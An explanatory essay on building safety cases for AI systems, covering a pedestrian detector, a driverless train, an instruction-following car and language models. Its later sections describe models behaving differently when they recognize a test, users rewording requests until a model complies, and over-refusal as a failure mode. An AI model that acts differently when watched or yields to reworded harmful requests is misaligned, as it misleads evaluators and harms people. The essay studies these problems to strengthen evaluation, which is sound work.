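| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The 93% comes from an example in AMLAS. The team checked in simulation that it suited SMIRK, but did not derive it from a tolerable number of collisions. The limit on false positives is much stricter than the limit on misses because the driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but can do nothing if the car stops suddenly for no reason. This reasoning depends on having a driver, so it could not justify the limits for a driverless car.

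The network alone exceeds the limit on false positives, so the safety case depends on the monitor. The monitor removes 307 false positives and adds 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres. About half of the network's original false positives were children whose predicted boxes fitted badly, and braking for them would have been correct. Most of the others were pyramids, which the team used as test obstacles. The monitor therefore causes roughly 17 misses for every pyramid it rejects.

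The average also doesn't show which pedestrians are missed. Of the 2,762 additional misses, 2,546 are images of men. Children make up a third of the images within 50 metres. If men make up another third, the system with the monitor misses about 8% of the men at that range, above the limit of 7%. The miss rate is even higher for partly hidden pedestrians, at 16% for the network alone and 22% with the monitor, but they appear in only 0.5% of the images and barely affect the total.

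The developers concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements, but this is doubtful for the last row of the table. The written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of five-image sequences, so the result of 2.3% fails it. The test passed because the team used a limit of 3%.

The team also tested the whole system in 25 simulated encounters, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions so that they covered every pair of conditions. SMIRK recognized the pedestrian at once in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car, travelling at 16 m/s, hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. The short distance does not fully explain this result, because the gap would have taken about a second to close and hard braking could have removed several metres per second in that time. A test of the network alone would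 have counted this encounter as a success.

SMIRK never braked for a pyramid, cone or other simple shape in 26 further runs. Even if these runs were independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that it brakes wrongly in fewer than about 11% of such encounters. The simulator also contains only what the team put in it, so the safety case is very weak evidence of how SMIRK would respond to bins, dogs and shadows on a real road. Zeller and Schnitzer observe that the argument is huge even for this restricted domain, and that it may still be incomplete.

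### A train that should be as good as its driver

The German project safe.trAIn built an example safety case for a driverless regional train that has to detect people and heavy obstacles on the track. Zeller (2025), in *safe.trAIn*, gives the target as "overall as good as driver" and translates it into a 1% probability of failure on demand. The project equates this probability with 1 minus recall, so the train may miss one obstacle in 100.

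The target counts failures per obstacle because regional trains rarely meet obstacles. If a train met one once in 10,000 hours, a detector that missed every obstacle would still fail only once in 10,000 hours, which could look acceptable. A 1% target is also practical to test, because testing it takes only about 300 independent encounters without a miss.

It is uncertain whether 1% matches a human driver. European rules allow a comparison with an existing system, but Thomas and Conrad describe conflicting estimates of driver performance. Assuming one human error per 1,000 hours leads to comparatively strict targets, whereas a study of accidents suggests looser ones, since it found that drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility.

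A recall target for detecting people on the track needs a distance as well as a percentage, partly because trains take so long to stop. At 120 km/h, with braking of 1 m/s², a train travels about 555 metres before it stops. A detector that found 99% of people at 300 metres would meet a 99% recall target and still fail to prevent most collisions at that speed. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (Tagiew and Balaji, 2025) provides some of the missing data, with 711 measurements of drivers' reaction times and distances to the obstacle. These were taken in controlled experiments at different speeds and with obstacles of different sizes and contrast.

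For the rest of the argument, the project listed 22 "AI safety concerns" and tried to show that it had dealt with each one. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers break a general concern, such as poor robustness, into specific ones, such as fog and heavy rain, and write a requirement for each that is either met or not. Some requirements are numerical. Others call for a review, such as having a certain number of independent experts approve the choice of network. Schnitzer and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold for every metric can create false confidence, because the effect of one component on the whole train may be unclear. They leave the judgement to a team of safety, AI and railway experts.

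Zeller and Schnitzer name suitable methods for 17 of the 22 concerns. The project could not demonstrate that it had dealt with four others: the gap between synthetic and real images, unreliability in rare cases, uncertainty, and changes in the data over time. All four are about differences between the test data and the real railway, so they limit how much the other results prove. The project set aside the remaining concern, that the meaning of the categories might change, because people will not evolve during the life of a train. That is reasonable for people but less so for vehicles, because new kinds can appear, as electric scooters did on the roads.

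Some of the project's metrics had no usable threshold. One of them measures how strongly a concept, defined by sample pictures, influences the network's answer. The concepts "person on the rails" and "vehicle on the rails" had identical scores, which suggested that the network was responding to something the pictures shared, such as their setting. Zeller lists the lack of clear guidelines for interpreting these scores as a disadvantage of the method.

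According to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, German inspection companies that took part in the project prepared a conceptual assessment. This somewhat supports the argument's structure, but it is not an approval of a train.

### A car that takes instructions

Some newer driving systems, called vision-language-action (VLA) systems, combine camera images with language, so a passenger can tell the car to overtake or turn back. In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a safety case for SimLingo, a VLA system that uses only a camera and drives in a simulator.

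Their hazard analysis covers what a dangerous instruction could cause in nine situations, including intersections, overtaking and reversing. They then wrote two reusable argument patterns with blanks for the details of a particular system. One supports the claim that the car rejects dangerous instructions, and the other that it accepts safe ones. Engineers who use the patterns have to supply their own metrics, thresholds and test results.

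The two claims need separate error rates, because a car that refused every instruction would satisfy the first perfectly. The tests must also pair each instruction with a scene, because "Overtake the truck" is safe on an empty road and dangerous when another car is approaching. If each instruction appears once in a safe scene and once in a dangerous one, a system that uses only the words will be wrong half the time.

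The analysis is weaker on safe instructions. Yu and colleagues give them no risk rating, since nothing hazardous is supposed to happen, and justify accepting them partly by the penalty points the car would otherwise collect in the simulator. But a car that ignores "Stop, there's a child behind us" may kill someone, so refusing a safe instruction needs a severity rating too. Yu and colleagues leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions, conflicts between inputs and the handling of uncertainty to later work.

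### Harmful compliance in language models

General-purpose language models have no operating domain as narrow as SMIRK's rural road. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) names three further differences from conventional systems. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. Many tasks have no agreed correct answer. A company that builds a product on another company's model may not be told when the model changes, so its test results may no longer apply to the version its customers use.

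The most direct safety metric is the rate of harmful compliance:

harmful compliance rate = harmful requests the model carries out / harmful requests tested

If a model refuses all 3,000 independent harmful requests in a test, its compliance rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, but only for requests like those tested. People who want harmful help can keep rewording a request until something works, whereas pedestrians do not search for the clothing that a detector handles worst. If the model complies with 1% of attempts, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If a wording that works every time becomes public, the average compliance rate from the test is almost irrelevant.

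The rate also depends on who decides that an answer is harmful, and a rude joke and a recipe for a nerve agent count equally unless the developer separates them. Developers also have to report how often the model refuses harmless requests, because of the trade-off that Desai and colleagues found.

Without a correct answer to test against, developers can compare the model with what people already use. Lee and colleagues call this marginal risk. In their case study, a system that evaluates government tenders, a natural comparison would be with the officials who did the work before. As with the train driver, there may be no measurement of how good the existing practice is. "No worse than before" is also a weak claim if the new system makes the same mistake in every case, while different officials would have made different mistakes.

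### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Some safety cases rest on inability, which means that the model cannot give serious help with a harmful task even if its safeguards fail. Lee and colleagues take one of their examples from a template by Goemans and colleagues for cyberattacks. An argument of this type has four steps:

1. Describe how someone could cause serious harm with the model's help.
2. Choose proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that need similar skills.
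3. Decide on the test conditions, such as the tools the model may use and the number of attempts.
4. Show that the model fails the tasks, and argue that it would therefore also fail at the real thing.

If engineers test a pedestrian detector with badly focused images, it scores too low and they are too cautious. If evaluators give a language model clumsy prompts or too few tools, it also scores too low, but in an inability argument a low score makes the model look safe. The argument therefore needs evidence that the evaluators got the best performance they could out of the model, and that real attackers would not do much better.

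Developers connect these tests to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Unlike an acceptance threshold, a capability threshold is usually described in words, so experts must decide what combination of test results counts as crossing it. If they cannot rule out that a model has crossed it, the cautious choice is to treat the model as if it had.

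### Biology: three results that answer different questions

Evidence about biological weapons shows why this judgement is difficult. The table sets two of Anthropic's threshold decisions beside a randomized trial.

| Evidence | Model | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Has it reached the lower threshold, for non-novel chemical or biological weapons? | Treated as reached |
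| Anthropic, November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Has it crossed the higher threshold, for novel ones? | Judged not crossed |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | Models from mid-2025 | Do they help novices complete a core set of laboratory tasks? | No significant difference |

The first decision appears in Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*. The trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory and help from language models made no significant difference. This result is consistent with Anthropic's strong precautions against that kind of help, because the models in the trial were more than a year older than Opus 5.5. The trial also studied beginners doing biology by hand, while the threshold is about weapons and is not limited to beginners.

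A trial can also find no significant difference when there is a real effect. Suppose the trial had two equal groups, and 10% of the novices without a model completed the tasks. Help from a model would have had to raise that share to about 27% for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller increase could still matter a great deal if the outcome were a weapon.

The trial nevertheless provides evidence that a safety case based only on written questions to the model would lack. Even if a model can answer difficult questions about laboratory work, a beginner using it may still contaminate the samples. The best evidence would be a similar trial with the current model, but a laboratory trial takes much longer than written tests, and the developer may release a newer model before it ends.

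The November decision depends even more on indirect evidence, because nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps people to make a new weapon. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but doubted that proxy tasks would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. This objection is serious, because proxy tasks give some warning when a series of models narrowly fails them, but none when results jump from failing most of them to passing them all.

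### When a model recognizes a test

A language model can sometimes tell from a prompt that it is being tested, for instance because the situation is oddly neat or resembles a published benchmark. The metric is then less informative if the model behaves differently in tests and in ordinary use. Let a be the share of test prompts that the model recognizes, r₁ its harmful compliance rate on those prompts and r₀ its rate on the others:

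measured rate = a · r₁ + (1 − a) · r₀

Suppose the model recognizes 80% of the test prompts as tests and refuses all of them, but complies with 5% of the others. The measured compliance rate is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 1%. In ordinary use, where few prompts look like tests, the rate could be close to 5%.

A model that recognizes test prompts also leaves evaluators with less evidence about ordinary use. If a model refused all of 1,000 harmful prompts, the failure rate would normally be below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If it recognized 800 of them as tests, only the other 200 refusals are informative about ordinary use, and the limit rises to 1.5%. Adding similar artificial prompts helps very little. Evaluators can instead rewrite the prompts to resemble real conversations and see whether the rate changes, although a model may still notice differences that the evaluators do not.

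In an inability template like the one for cyberattacks, the problem belongs in the third step, where the developer must justify the test conditions. Because of recognition, results under those conditions may not carry over to real use, so the safety case needs a separate claim that they do, with its own evidence. The templates of Lee and colleagues allow several kinds of evidence for such a claim, including field data and studies of the model's internal workings. They also link claims to measurements that continue after release, so the developer can revise the case when the model or its behaviour changes.

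Field data work well for frequent, minor harms. If a model complies with 1% of harmful requests in tests and 5% in service, monitoring should soon reveal the difference. For a rare catastrophe, waiting for field data would mean waiting for the harm to happen, so the developer has to rely on realistic tests and on safeguards that still work if the model behaves worse in service than it did in testing.
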